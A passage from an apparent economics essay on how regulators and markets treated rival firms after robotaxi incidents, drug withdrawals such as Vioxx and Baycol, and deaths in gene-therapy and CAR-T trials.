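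This case is weaker evidence of a targeted measure than it seems. The California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, although elsewhere it gives counts as high as three. If Waymo was the only company carrying the public on freeways in driverless cars, a ban on all companies would have removed exactly the same cars. The difference between banning one company and banning all of them will matter only when a rival is ready to offer such trips. Waymo's passengers also had few other driverless cars to switch to, and most didn't need one, since its service on ordinary streets continued.

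California didn't treat every Waymo request as suspect, either. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) approved a filing Waymo had made in January. Its approval letter took effect on 14 August 2026, while Waymo was still bringing its cars back onto freeways after the May pause.

Federal regulators warned self-driving developers generally but still gave one rival, Zoox, its most important permission so far. In July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services. The same month, the agency exempted Zoox from some vehicle standards, which lets it deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years and charge for rides. Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reports both the letter and the exemption.

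### Xiaomi in Anhui, 2025

China's industry-wide response followed a crash involving an ordinary private car. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon made by the Chinese phone company, was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver assistance switched on. Roadworks had closed the lane. The system issued a warning and began to slow the car, and the driver took over only a few seconds before it hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The car's three occupants, all university students, died.

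On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in representatives of about 60 carmakers. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and not to test or upgrade such systems by sending software to customers' cars without approval. The ministry had published stricter rules on software updates a month before the crash, so the crash probably sped up a policy that was already under way.

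Xiaomi also lost customers. Analysts' estimates suggest its new orders fell by roughly half between March and April. Its deliveries barely changed, from more than 29,000 cars in March to more than 28,000 in April, because Xiaomi, like Airbus and Boeing, was still working through a long waiting list. Demand had recovered by June, when Xiaomi took about 289,000 orders for its next model in the first hour.

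It is unclear how many of the lost buyers went to rivals. Some may have bought another electric car, and others may have waited for Xiaomi's new model. Rivals could take these orders, but they could no longer advertise their own driver-assistance systems as they had. That hurt a company like Xpeng, which had built its brand on driver assistance, more than it hurt a carmaker that sold mainly on price.

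Regulators eventually singled out Xiaomi's product. In September 2025 the company recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update, after the market regulator found that the driver assistance might not adequately recognise or handle extreme situations on motorways. The industry-wide measure took less than three weeks and the targeted one almost six months, whereas in California the targeted measure usually comes first.

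### Baidu in Wuhan, 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Local media cited by Hu, a writer for Bamboo Works, reported that some passengers sat in stalled cars for nearly two hours. There were no reports of injuries. The police thought a system fault was the likely cause. Apollo Go was China's largest robotaxi service, operating in 26 cities and giving more than 300,000 rides a week at its peak.

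Officials suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. On 14 April three ministries called for safety checks nationwide. China also stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars to any company. According to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, companies could keep running what they had but could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said that their Chinese services were operating normally.

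The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and that Reuters could not immediately verify its report. Investors believed the report, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong that day, while Pony AI and WeRide each fell by around 2%. Hu gives larger falls for the rivals, 5.5% and 4.7%, and a smaller one for Baidu, 2.8%. Bloomberg's figures may differ because it seems to have written while the market was open.

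On the higher figures, Pony AI and WeRide lost a larger share of their value than Baidu, the company whose cars had stopped. Investors didn't necessarily blame them more, since Baidu earns most of its money from other businesses, while Pony AI and WeRide are mainly self-driving companies that had yet to make a profit and needed to expand. The figures are also raw share price movements on a single day, not abnormal returns, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

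The freeze also stopped rivals from replacing Baidu in Wuhan, as one normally would have, though share prices can't isolate this effect. A company without a service in the city could not start one, and a company that had one could not add cars. In the formula from the previous section, *k*, the number of additional customers a rival has room for, was close to zero wherever the rival's existing cars were busy. There was demand, as users in Dongguan, another city where Baidu had paused its cars, complained that the service had disappeared. The freeze therefore protected the market leader from losing its place to rivals.

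### When permits resumed, and on what terms

Hu expected the pause to set China's robotaxi programme back, perhaps by a year or more, but it ended sooner. Bloomberg reported on 24 July, again based on unnamed sources, that China had begun to issue permits again, gradually and only in some cities, after an industry-wide review ended in late June. The Star carries the story as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

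One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Momenta announced it on 21 July, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). The permit covered only tests, not a commercial service without a safety driver. Tessier adds in *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) that each city had to do its own safety assessment before allowing new trials. Shenzhen had meanwhile revised its rules to make entry easier for companies, so a newcomer there may have ended up with better terms than before the outage.

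Residents of Wuhan had been posting videos of Baidu's cars back on the road since early July, some with safety drivers inside. That was slightly before the first reported new permits, so rivals were free to expand for hardly any of the time Baidu was absent.

Permission to carry paying passengers took longer. *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xpeng received a licence in October 2026 to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, as a last major test before full commercial approval. *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026) reported on 1 December that Pony.ai had received permits for road tests in Changsha. The company had said in April that its preparations for Changsha were going to plan. The permits came more than seven months later, though they might have taken several months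 even without the freeze.

### Why were some measures targeted and others industry-wide?

The table also includes a smaller Chinese case that Hu describes. In December 2025, a self-driving car operated by Hello, a company better known for bike sharing, had an accident in Zhuzhou.

| Case | People harmed | Measures against the company | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | One killed | Arizona suspended its tests | A few paused for weeks or months |
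| Cruise, California, 2023 | One seriously injured | Lost its driverless permits | Waymo kept its permits and gained new ones |
| Xiaomi, Anhui, 2025 | Three killed | Software recall after six months | Limits on advertising and updates for about 60 carmakers |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, 2025 | Two reportedly taken to hospital | Local service suspended for a time | No wider measure reported |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | None reported | Wuhan service suspended | No new permits for about three months |
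| Waymo, California, 2026 | None | Barred from freeways | Permits unchanged |

The number of people harmed explains little of the difference. The broadest robotaxi freeze followed an outage in which no one was reported hurt, while the death in Arizona led to a measure against Uber alone. Among airlines, by contrast, share prices suggested that rivals suffer more after deadlier crashes.

The regulator's legal powers explain more of the difference. California's DMV grants a permit to each company and can suspend it for reasons listed in its regulations, much as a drug regulator can put one company's clinical trial on hold. To bind every company, it normally has to write new regulations and take public comments, which takes years. Its updated rules arrived in 2026 and, according to Sierra Daily News, include stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for the staff who assist cars remotely,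 and wider enforcement tools. Those rules also bind Waymo and Zoox, so rivals did eventually face new obligations, though it is hard to say how much Cruise's accident contributed to them.

Chinese ministries can move much faster. They can call companies or city officials to a meeting and tell them what to do, and local governments then withhold permits. But they don't necessarily use this power against every company after an accident. After the one in Zhuzhou, officials seem to have suspended only the local service. In late 2024, they froze permits for several months without any accident, after taxi drivers and other residents of Wuhan had protested that Baidu's robotaxis would take jobs. The 2026 freeze may therefore have reflected officials' worry about public anger as much as a technical judgment about rivals' cars.

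A second possible explanation is that the Cruise failure looked specific to one company, while the Xiaomi crash pointed to a problem across the industry. Cruise's car dragged a woman because of a flaw in how its own software made a particular decision, which Cruise could describe and fix by recalling its 950 cars. Waymo's cars ran on different software. The Xiaomi crash involved a type of assistance system that could suddenly hand a difficult situation back to the driver, and advertising that encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Dozens of carmakers were selling such systems, so a rule for Xiaomi alone would have left the same danger in other cars.

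Baidu's outage lies between these. Neither Baidu nor the government has disclosed details of the cause. A server failure at Baidu would have had little to do with Pony AI, but a weakness in the way any large fleet relies on a central system might have caused a similar outage there. An official who couldn't tell which it was had a reason to check every company. But nobody knew the full cause of Uber's crash in the first week either, and Arizona still suspended only Uber. Uncertainty about the cause seems to make an industry-wide measure possible, but not inevitable.

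### Does hiding the facts lead to targeted punishment?

When a company conceals facts about an accident, a regulator has an unusually good reason to act against that company alone. An unsafe manoeuvre by a Cruise car might raise doubts about all robotaxis, but Cruise's management was responsible for the misleading account of the accident, and Waymo had no part in it. California's regulations also make misrepresentation a ground for suspension in its own right, so the DMV could act on it without first deciding how safe driverless cars are in general.

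But concealment isn't necessary for a regulator to single out one company. The DMV acted against Waymo alone in 2026 without accusing it of hiding anything. Concealment seems to have affected how severe the punishment was. Waymo lost access to freeways but kept its service on city streets, while Cruise lost all its driverless operations in the state and had to win back officials' trust before it could return. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise's car had seriously injured someone and Waymo's had not. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV might still have suspended it, but a shorter or narrower suspension would have been more likely, and GM might have kept funding Cruise for longer.

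Concealment can also harm rivals when a company withholds the cause of an accident, because officials and customers can't rule out that its competitors have the same flaw. Baidu may have told regulators everything, but its public silence made it harder for Pony AI and WeRide to show that their cars were different. Lying about what happened, by contrast, makes the failure look like one company's fault.

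### How many companies, and how mature an industry?

The number of companies involved probably affected how officials could respond. San Francisco had two large driverless services in 2023, and the DMV already had a file on each, so it could suspend one and keep monitoring the other. China had several operators spread over many cities, each with its own regulator. It was simpler for a ministry in Beijing to ask every city to check its own companies than to judge each company itself. This is even more true of driver assistance, which about 60 carmakers sold.

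The effect of a measure on rivals changed as the industry matured. In 2018 companies were still testing, and they lost little more than some data in a pause of several weeks. By 2023 Waymo had a working product and a record of driverless trips that officials could examine, so they didn't have to judge it by what Cruise had done. In China in 2026 the leading companies were trying to expand quickly. A freeze on new cars and cities hurts a company at that stage more than one that has finished growing, even if both have perfectly safe cars.

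Maturity alone doesn't protect rivals, since Baidu's service was about as large in early 2026 as Waymo's had been a year before. National competition may also have mattered. Bloomberg described Beijing as wanting to lead the United States in self-driving cars but worrying about safety and jobs. That would help explain its sudden freeze and the fairly quick return.

Six cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. All three American measures that bound a company were targeted, and both industry-wide measures came from China. The two countries differ in their laws, their politics, the number of competitors and how much companies disclose, and any of these could be the reason. The Hello case is useful because it breaks the pattern, but Hello was a small operator and its accident attracted much less attention than a hundred stalled cars did. The cases are also all accidents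 that made news, and an accident that led to no measure is less likely to be included.

### How much of Waymo's growth would have happened anyway?

Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week to 100,000 about as fast as it had planned before Cruise's accident. In May 2023, five months before the accident, it said that it aimed to increase its rides tenfold by the following summer, and it announced 100,000 a week in August 2024. This suggests that Cruise's collapse doesn't explain Waymo's growth, though companies often miss such targets, and perhaps Waymo would have missed this one if Cruise had still been competing.

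There were also too few Cruise passengers to explain Waymo's growth. If Cruise had been giving as many rides as Waymo, 10,000 a week, and all its passengers had switched, they would account for about 11% of the 90,000 weekly rides that Waymo added. Even this is probably too high, because Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, which nearly 300,000 people had joined since it opened. Like Airbus, Waymo already had more customers than it could serve. The number of cars and the areas covered by its permits limited its rides, so Cruise's former passengers could only make the queue longer.

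Cruise had planned to expand to many more cities, and if it had grown as fast as Waymo, the two might now share the market. But it might also have failed without the accident. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022 because it cost too much and profits were too far away, and GM gave similar reasons when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. The accident and the suspension probably brought GM's decision forward. They also left Waymo with almost no driverless competition in its main markets for at least a year, which may be worth more to Waymo than the extra rides.

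## Do drug makers gain when a rival's medicine is withdrawn?

A drug maker can usually produce more pills within months, so a queue like Airbus's rarely stops it from taking on a rival's patients. Regulators also tend to act on one medicine at a time, which leaves the others on sale. Whether rivals gain therefore depends mostly on whether doctors and patients see the danger as limited to one medicine or shared by every medicine that works the same way.

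### How a medicine leaves the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a company to withdraw a medicine that turns out to be dangerous. If the company refuses, the FDA can begin proceedings to force the withdrawal, but Cawley and Rizzo mention only one refusal, by the maker of a diabetes drug in 1976. Withdrawals are uncommon. Of nearly 6,000 medicines approved between 1969 and 2002, 75 had left the market by 2005, according to Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*.

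Researchers sort medicines into drug classes. Drugs in the same class usually act on the body in the same way, though some classifications also group drugs simply because they treat similar conditions.

### Vioxx and the drugs most like it

Vioxx was Merck's painkiller for arthritis. Ibuprofen, naproxen and other older anti-inflammatory drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so the older drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx and its competitors, Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra, mainly block COX-2. They relieved pain no better than the older drugs but were easier on the stomach. Rotthoff (2007), in *Product Liability Litigation*, puts the price of Vioxx at up to $3 a pill and that of naproxen at about six cents.

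Merck had been testing Vioxx against a placebo in 2,600 patients to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes, and the difference began to appear after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 and lost $26.8 billion of market value that day. *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006) reports that Pfizer's shares rose by 1.4%, then fell over the following months as people became wary of the whole class of drugs.

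Collins and colleagues measured changes in prescriptions using quarterly Medicaid claims from 48 states and Washington DC from 2001 to 2005. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They modelled the logarithm of the number of prescriptions, allowing for existing trends and differences between states, so a coefficient *c* means a proportional change of e^*c* − 1. For example, the coefficient of 0.149 for Celebrex means that its prescriptions rose by 16%.

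| | How it works | After Vioxx's withdrawal | After April 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra | Blocks mainly COX-2 | −52% | Withdrawn |
| Celebrex | Blocks mainly COX-2 | +16% | −19% |
| Older anti-inflammatories | Block COX-1 and COX-2 | +9% | −6% (not significant) |
| Other painkillers | Don't reduce inflammation | +16% | +2% (not significant) |

The two drugs closest to Vioxx moved in opposite directions, so similarity alone can't explain the first few months. In December 2004, Bextra received a prominent warning about severe skin reactions and about its use after heart surgery, so its 52% fall is not purely a result of Vioxx's withdrawal. The same month, researchers stopped a Celebrex trial because patients taking the drug had more heart problems. Celebrex's 16% gain is an average over a short period that probably includes both a rise and the beginning of a fall. *Actions following adverse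 drug events* reports the same pattern in Australia, where Celebrex prescriptions rose at first after Vioxx's withdrawal and then fell markedly.

On 7 April 2005 Pfizer withdrew Bextra at the FDA's request. The FDA also demanded its strongest type of warning on Celebrex and a milder one on the older anti-inflammatories. Celebrex lost all its earlier gains, but more Bextra patients still switched to it than to any other drug. It picked up about a third of Bextra's prescriptions, while a painkiller called Mobic took 26%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer Recovers Some Loss in Shift to Celebrex*.

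### Where the patients and the money went

The drop in new users was larger than any of the changes in the table. Collins and colleagues also used a national household survey that follows each person for two years. Among adults who had not taken a COX-2 drug the year before, 3.5% started one in 2003 but only 0.5% did in 2005. This puts *z* from the first section, the share of expected newcomers who stay away, at about 85%. The survey is annual, so this figure combines the effects of both withdrawals and the new warnings.

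Of the 206 people in the survey who took Vioxx in 2004, only 12% took any COX-2 drug the next year. About 30% took an older anti-inflammatory, compared with 16% of an earlier group of Vioxx users in the year after they reported taking Vioxx. Many could go back to the older drugs fairly easily because they had never needed a COX-2 drug. In Australia, official guidance reserved COX-2 drugs for patients at particular risk, such as those with a history of stomach trouble, but doctors prescribed them much more widely, according to *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia*.

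The makers of the older drugs gained many patients but little of the money that had been spent on COX-2 drugs. Between 2004 and 2005, Medicaid prescriptions for COX-2 drugs fell by 4.4 million, while those for older anti-inflammatories rose by 2.2 million and those for other painkillers by 0.5 million. Prescriptions for older anti-inflammatories had also risen by 0.9 million the year before, so some of that increase would have come anyway. Medicaid's spending on COX-2 drugs fell by $424 million, but its spending on all the alternatives in the study rose by only $78 million. Medicaid paid an average of $103 for a COX-2 prescription and $11 for an older anti-inflammatory, which was usually a generic that any of several companies could supply.

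The best-placed rival had a patented drug, Mobic, that doctors did not associate too closely with Vioxx. Mobic blocks COX-2 somewhat more than COX-1, and the Australian study of prescriptions counts it as a COX-2 inhibitor. But an industry forecast carried by PharmiWeb raised Mobic's expected 2005 sales from $442 million to $996 million, on the grounds that its American sellers could distance it from the class. Mobic's share of Bextra's former patients and its growth in Australia both suggest that this strategy worked, and that how similar two drugs seem depends partly on how companies describe them.

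### Seven earlier withdrawals

Cawley and Rizzo looked for a general pattern across seven medicines, from six classes, that companies withdrew between 1997 and 2001. They used the same household survey, with 124,314 annual observations of adults. They compared the odds that a person used one of the remaining drugs in a class with the odds in the year before the withdrawal, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and the general growth in prescriptions.

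| Withdrawn medicine | Treated | Its share of the class | Odds of using a remaining drug a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondimin and Redux (1997) | Obesity | 46.9% | −33% |
| Duract (1998) | Pain | 1.2% | −11% |
| Posicor (1998) | High blood pressure | 0.3% | −4% (not significant) |
| Propulsid (2000) | Heartburn | 57.7% | +54% |
| Lotronex (2000) | Irritable bowel syndrome | 8.1% | −32% |
| Baycol (2001) | High cholesterol | 4.7% | +52% |

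The published version, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), concludes that the evidence of harm to the remaining drugs is stronger than the evidence of gains. This fairly summarizes the table, but several of the estimates probably reflect mainly factors other than the withdrawals.

Baycol was one of the statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. Every user has to stop taking a withdrawn drug, so *q* is 1, and the rivals' gain as a share of their existing users can't exceed *s* × *a* / *b*. Baycol had 4.7% of the market and its rivals had 95.3%. In the survey, 19 of 37 Baycol users moved to another statin, so the gain would be at most 0.51 × 4.7 / 95.3, or about 2.5%. Baycol's patients could not have produced anything like a 52% increase. Cawley and Rizzo point out that statin use had already been climbing for years.

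It is just as doubtful that Duract's withdrawal caused the fall in the use of painkillers. The remaining drugs in its class were older anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen and naproxen, and in 1999, the year after the withdrawal, their users were switching to Vioxx and Celebrex. Competition from these new drugs is a more likely explanation for the decline than fear caused by a medicine with 1% of the market. Lotronex's "rivals" included Carafate, although Zhang lists Carafate as an ulcer drug and puts Lotronex in a class of its own.

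The obesity result is probably real, but it doesn't show that patients feared similar drugs. Doctors had often prescribed Pondimin together with phentermine (the combination known as fen-phen). Phentermine was one of the drugs left in the class, so Pondimin's withdrawal removed a drug it was often prescribed with as well as a competitor. Of the 19 people in the survey who took Pondimin or Redux in 1997, 18 stopped taking obesity drugs.

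Of these cases, Propulsid's withdrawal shows the clearest gain for rivals. Propulsid had more than half of its market, so it had enough patients to account for a 54% increase, and the odds of starting one of the remaining drugs more than doubled in the first year. Even in this case, use had been growing before the withdrawal.

The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Cawley and Rizzo cite one study in which rivals' shares rose after withdrawals and another in which they fell by about 1%. Collins and colleagues describe a third study, of 18 announcements about dangerous drugs, in which rivals' sales did not change significantly but their shares fell. Its authors suspected that investors expected stricter regulation, as they probably did after the Tylenol poisonings.

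### What rivals did with their sales staff

Drug companies compete for a withdrawn medicine's patients mainly by sending representatives to doctors. *The Serendipity of Unintended Experiments* (Overton, 2002) reports that Pfizer, Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb increased visits for their own statins within 24 hours of Bayer's withdrawal of Baycol on 8 August 2001, and kept them up for two to four weeks. The data came from doctors' daily reports, collected by a company Overton co-founded.

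The companies couldn't hire and train staff that quickly, so they took visits away from other products. Pfizer cut visits for its blood-pressure drug Norvasc by 15% within two weeks, and Norvasc's share of the prescriptions that doctors intended to write fell by 7%. Bristol-Myers Squibb cut visits for a diabetes drug by about 25%, and that drug's share also fell by 7%. Makers of competing blood-pressure and diabetes drugs may therefore have gained from the failure of a cholesterol drug. Temporary dips in two products are weak evidence of cause and effect, though the timing is consistent with it.

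Despite the burst, average visits did not rise for every rival drug. Zhang found that after the withdrawal they rose by 53% for Merck's Zocor and 15% for Pfizer's Lipitor but fell by 28% for Bristol-Myers Squibb's Pravachol.

Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls*, ask whether a rival should rush in at all. In their game-theoretic model, the rival sells one drug in the affected class and another elsewhere. Before it knows whether a recall will happen, it chooses how much to spend on defending the class's reputation. Afterwards it divides its sales effort between the two drugs. Three things matter most:

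- The probability of a recall affects how much it is worth spending on defence beforehand.
- Some doctors will go on prescribing drugs from the class without any visits. The size of this loyal group affects how much there is to gain from more selling.
- Selling the two drugs together may be cheaper or more expensive than selling them separately. If it is cheaper, for example because one visit can cover both, the company should raise or lower its effort on both together. If it is more expensive, the best choice can be to stop promoting one of them entirely.

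Bala and colleagues cite evidence that companies usually put more effort into the affected class, and use a model of what companies should do to show that this can be a mistake. If doctors are abandoning the class, a visit to a doctor may achieve more for a drug in a different class. The model doesn't establish how often companies make this mistake.

### When similarity hurts a rival

A drug's withdrawal can hurt or help rivals that work the same way. After Vioxx was withdrawn, Celebrex, which works the same way, came under the same suspicion from 2005 onwards, and patients moved to older anti-inflammatories that work differently. Rezulin, a diabetes drug, had a different effect on its rivals when its maker withdrew it in 2000 because it caused liver failure. Cawley and Rizzo left Rezulin out because they thought it had no competitors in its class, but Zhang identifies two, Actos and Avandia,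 and concludes that both gained.

Zhang's estimates are less convincing than that conclusion. The model has one term for the change in a brand's sales after the withdrawal and another for the change in the effect of sales visits. Zhang treats the first term as the gain, but that is correct only for a brand that receives no visits. For Actos, the first term is 1.37 and the second is −0.029 per unit of visits. At the average of 85 units, the combined effect is 1.37 − 0.029 × 85 = −1.1, which would mean that sales fell by two thirds. Neither 1.37 nor −1.1 is believable as the size of the effect. Still, each drug later sold more than $1 billion a year, so doctors clearly did not reject them for resembling Rezulin.

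Zhang attributes the differences between cases to the size of the withdrawn product, since rivals have more to gain when a large one fails. But the cases don't fit this explanation closely. By Zhang's count, Baycol had 2% of its class's revenue and Duract had 3%, yet Zhang finds gains for Baycol's rivals and losses for Duract's. However, none of the eight estimates of losses after Duract is statistically significant at the 5% level.

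A better explanation is whether the danger comes from a feature the drugs share. The FDA judged that Rezulin was more toxic to the liver than Actos and Avandia, so doctors had an official reason to think the problem was specific to Rezulin. With Vioxx, doctors did not know at first whether the danger was limited to that drug. Celebrex gained during this uncertainty, then lost once trials of three different drugs pointed to COX-2 inhibition itself. Contagion therefore depends on what doctors believe about the cause, and it can begin months after the accident.

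One Australian case is hard to reconcile even with this version. Lumiracoxib, a new COX-2 drug from Novartis, became eligible for public subsidy there in the second half of 2006, nearly two years after Vioxx's withdrawal. According to *Actions following adverse drug events*, doctors adopted it faster than they had adopted Mobic in 2002, before the scandal, and within about a year it was used about as much as Celebrex and Mobic. Perhaps doctors believed that a newer drug had solved the problem, or they still had patients whose stomachs couldn't tolerate older drugs. Australia withdrew lumiracoxib in 2007 because it damaged the liver, a different danger from the one that led to Vioxx's withdrawal.

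## What does a death in one company's clinical trial do to rival trials?

When a company withdraws a medicine, patients can often switch to another already on sale. A therapy still in trials has no customers to lose, and its rivals usually have none either. The companies depend on investors' money and compete to win approval first. They need a regulator's permission at every stage, and their designs are still changing, so a death in one trial can make a rival rework its therapy as well as frighten its investors. In these ways, therapies in trials resemble a technology race more closely than products on sale do. But many trial patients will die soon without treatment, so officials accept risks that they would not accept in a taxi or an aeroplane.

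### How a clinical hold works

The FDA can stop a trial by placing a clinical hold on it. During a hold, the sponsor (the company or university responsible for the trial) can't give the treatment to new patients and usually has to stop giving it to existing ones. A partial hold restricts only part of a trial, such as the highest dose. The sponsor investigates, proposes changes and waits for the FDA to lift the hold, which can take days or years.

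The FDA puts a trial on hold if it would expose participants to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", as Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for gene therapies, put it (quoted in CGTLive's *FDA Revokes Sarepta's Platform Technology Designation for Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Vector*, 2025). This test concerns the people in a particular trial, so a hold normally covers only that trial. But the FDA can put several companies' trials on hold at once if they share a danger. It also receives confidential safety reports from all the companies, so it can compare a failed product with its rivals much better than investors can.

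### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a rare disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The researchers used a weakened cold virus, called an adenovirus, as the vector to carry a working copy of the faulty gene into patients' cells. Gelsinger was the 18th patient and was in the highest-dose group. He had a severe immune reaction and died on 17 September, four days after the infusion.

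The FDA halted all human trials at Penn's gene-therapy institute in January 2000, and the university later closed the programme, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019). Investigators found that the researchers had not promptly told the FDA about serious side effects in two earlier patients. The researchers also had not told Gelsinger about those side effects or about two monkeys killed by high doses. The institute's director, James Wilson, had a stake in the company that owned the technology. As with Cruise, the missing information gave officials a reason to act against one organisation in particular.

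Most other universities and companies could continue their trials, but under closer supervision. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health increased inspections and set up a new system for reporting side effects. Late reporting clearly extended beyond Penn. The agencies disclosed that 691 volunteers in gene-therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these incidents promptly, as the rules required. Many volunteers were already very sick, so the therapies didn't necessarily cause these events.

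### Was there a lost decade?

The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who later helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, told Distillations that the death made gene therapy "go away, mostly, for at least a decade". Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025) also reports that public and private funding dried up. Doudna did not work on gene therapy at the time, so her account is better evidence of the field's bad reputation than of how much research its members did.

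The number of new gene-therapy trials fell only slightly after 1999. The Journal of Gene Medicine's worldwide register lists roughly 100 a year in the early 2000s, more than in most of the 1990s. Investment could still have fallen, because many of the trials were small academic studies, and each counts the same as a large company programme.

Some funding also continued. Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009) reports that a grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid for Wilson's laboratory to look for safer vectors. The laboratory found 120 new adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which provoke a weaker immune response than adenoviruses, and sent them to 700 researchers. One grant is weak evidence about total funding, but a large company was willing to fund even the scientist who had led the fatal trial.

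The field had another disaster in a French trial for children with a severe immune deficiency, where four of the ten patients developed leukaemia within a few years and one died. The trial's vector, a retrovirus, had inserted itself near genes that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA temporarily stopped all American trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, no matter who ran them. This hold was wider than the one at Penn, and any slowdown from then on had at least two causes, Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases.

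A third cause was that gene therapy didn't work very well yet. By 1999 it had helped only a few people, so supporters had few successes to weigh against a death. Wilson told Scientific American that the field was heading for trouble anyway and that Gelsinger's death merely triggered it. Wilson has an obvious interest in believing this, but the leukaemia cases and the shortage of effective treatments make it plausible.

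"Lost decade" therefore fairly describes the field's reputation, and perhaps commercial investment, but not the research. Rivals lost time after Gelsinger's death, but they also learned which vector to avoid, and researchers used part of the decade to replace it. Wilson's team concluded that adenoviruses might never be safe enough and switched to AAVs. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, an AAV treatment for a fatal nerve disease in infants.

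### Juno, Kite and Novartis, 2016–2017

In August 2017, the FDA approved what it called the first gene therapy in the United States. It was a CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a cancer patient, a company alters the cells' genes so that they attack the cancer, and doctors put them back. Juno, Kite and Novartis had been competing to be first. Juno had planned to apply by early 2017 for approval of JCAR015, a treatment for adults with an aggressive leukaemia, based on a 110-patient trial called Rocket.

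On 7 July 2016 Juno announced that the FDA had put its Rocket trial on hold. Three patients in their twenties had died of swelling in the brain, one in May and two the week before. Juno's shares fell 30% in after-hours trading, Kite's about 9% and those of Bluebird Bio, another CAR-T developer, 3.5%, according to Fortune's *Pharma Shares Drop After FDA Stops Cancer Therapy Trial for Patient Deaths* (2016). Novartis's shares did not move, but the company sold so many other medicines that its shares would hardly have shown an effect.

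Juno blamed fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug it had added to prepare patients for the T cells. Within days the FDA let the trial continue without it. Then two more patients died of brain swelling, and on 23 November Juno itself halted the trial. Its shares fell 44% before the market opened, from $29.88 to $16.55, as Keown (2016) reports in *Juno Halts CAR-T Trial for Second Time Following Additional Patient Deaths*. Kite's shares fell nearly 4%.

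Juno's shares fell further after the second announcement than after the first, but Kite's fell less than half as much as they had the first time. Investors had probably become more confident that the fault was Juno's. The comparison is rough, because these are raw price movements, mostly outside normal trading hours, and Kite had published encouraging results in September.

Juno gave up on JCAR015 on 1 March 2017. By then the treatment had killed five of the 38 patients who had received it, or 13%. Juno would have had to restart testing from the first phase, and Xconomy's *After Trial Deaths, Juno Pivots and Scraps Lead CAR-T Therapy* estimated that the company was at least a year or two behind its competitors. Novartis won approval on 30 August 2017 and Kite on 18 October. Gilead, a larger drug company, had already agreed to buy Kite for $11.9 billion.

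Kite's 9% fall in July 2016 thus didn't predict that it would be one of the winners. But the fall was reasonable if investors saw a 9% chance that Kite's therapy had the same flaw and would be worthless, and a 91% chance that nothing had changed. The more likely outcome then happened. Even Juno's shares recovered. In January 2018 the drug company Celgene agreed to buy them for $87 each, more than five times their price on the morning of the second halt, largely because Juno was developing a better CAR-T product.

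It is less clear that Juno's failure helped its rivals win approval. Kite was applying to treat lymphoma and Novartis to treat leukaemia in children, so neither needed Juno's patients, and both would probably have won approval at about the same time without Juno's failure. But the failure did improve their market position. Juno might otherwise have been first to win approval, and its next product, JCAR017, was not approved until February 2021. Kite therefore had more than three years in lymphoma without competition from Juno, although JCAR017 might have taken nearly as long even without the deaths.

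### Why did the FDA stop only Juno's trial?

The FDA rarely explains its holds in public, so outsiders have to infer its reasons. The best clue is that, as Xconomy points out, other companies were using the same chemotherapy drugs without reporting any fatal brain swelling. Kite gave the drugs at lower intensity, according to an analyst quoted in Fortune. Whether or not the intensity mattered, rivals' patients served as a comparison group, and their results suggested that the problem was specific to Juno.

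Juno would not have stood out for its number of deaths alone. Its chief executive said that the 13% death rate was roughly in line with other CAR-T trials in similar patients, and an oncologist told Xconomy that bone-marrow transplants kill 15% to 20% of patients. But all five deaths had the same rare cause, which was unusual. The FDA also distinguished between Juno's own products and did not include JCAR017 in its hold.

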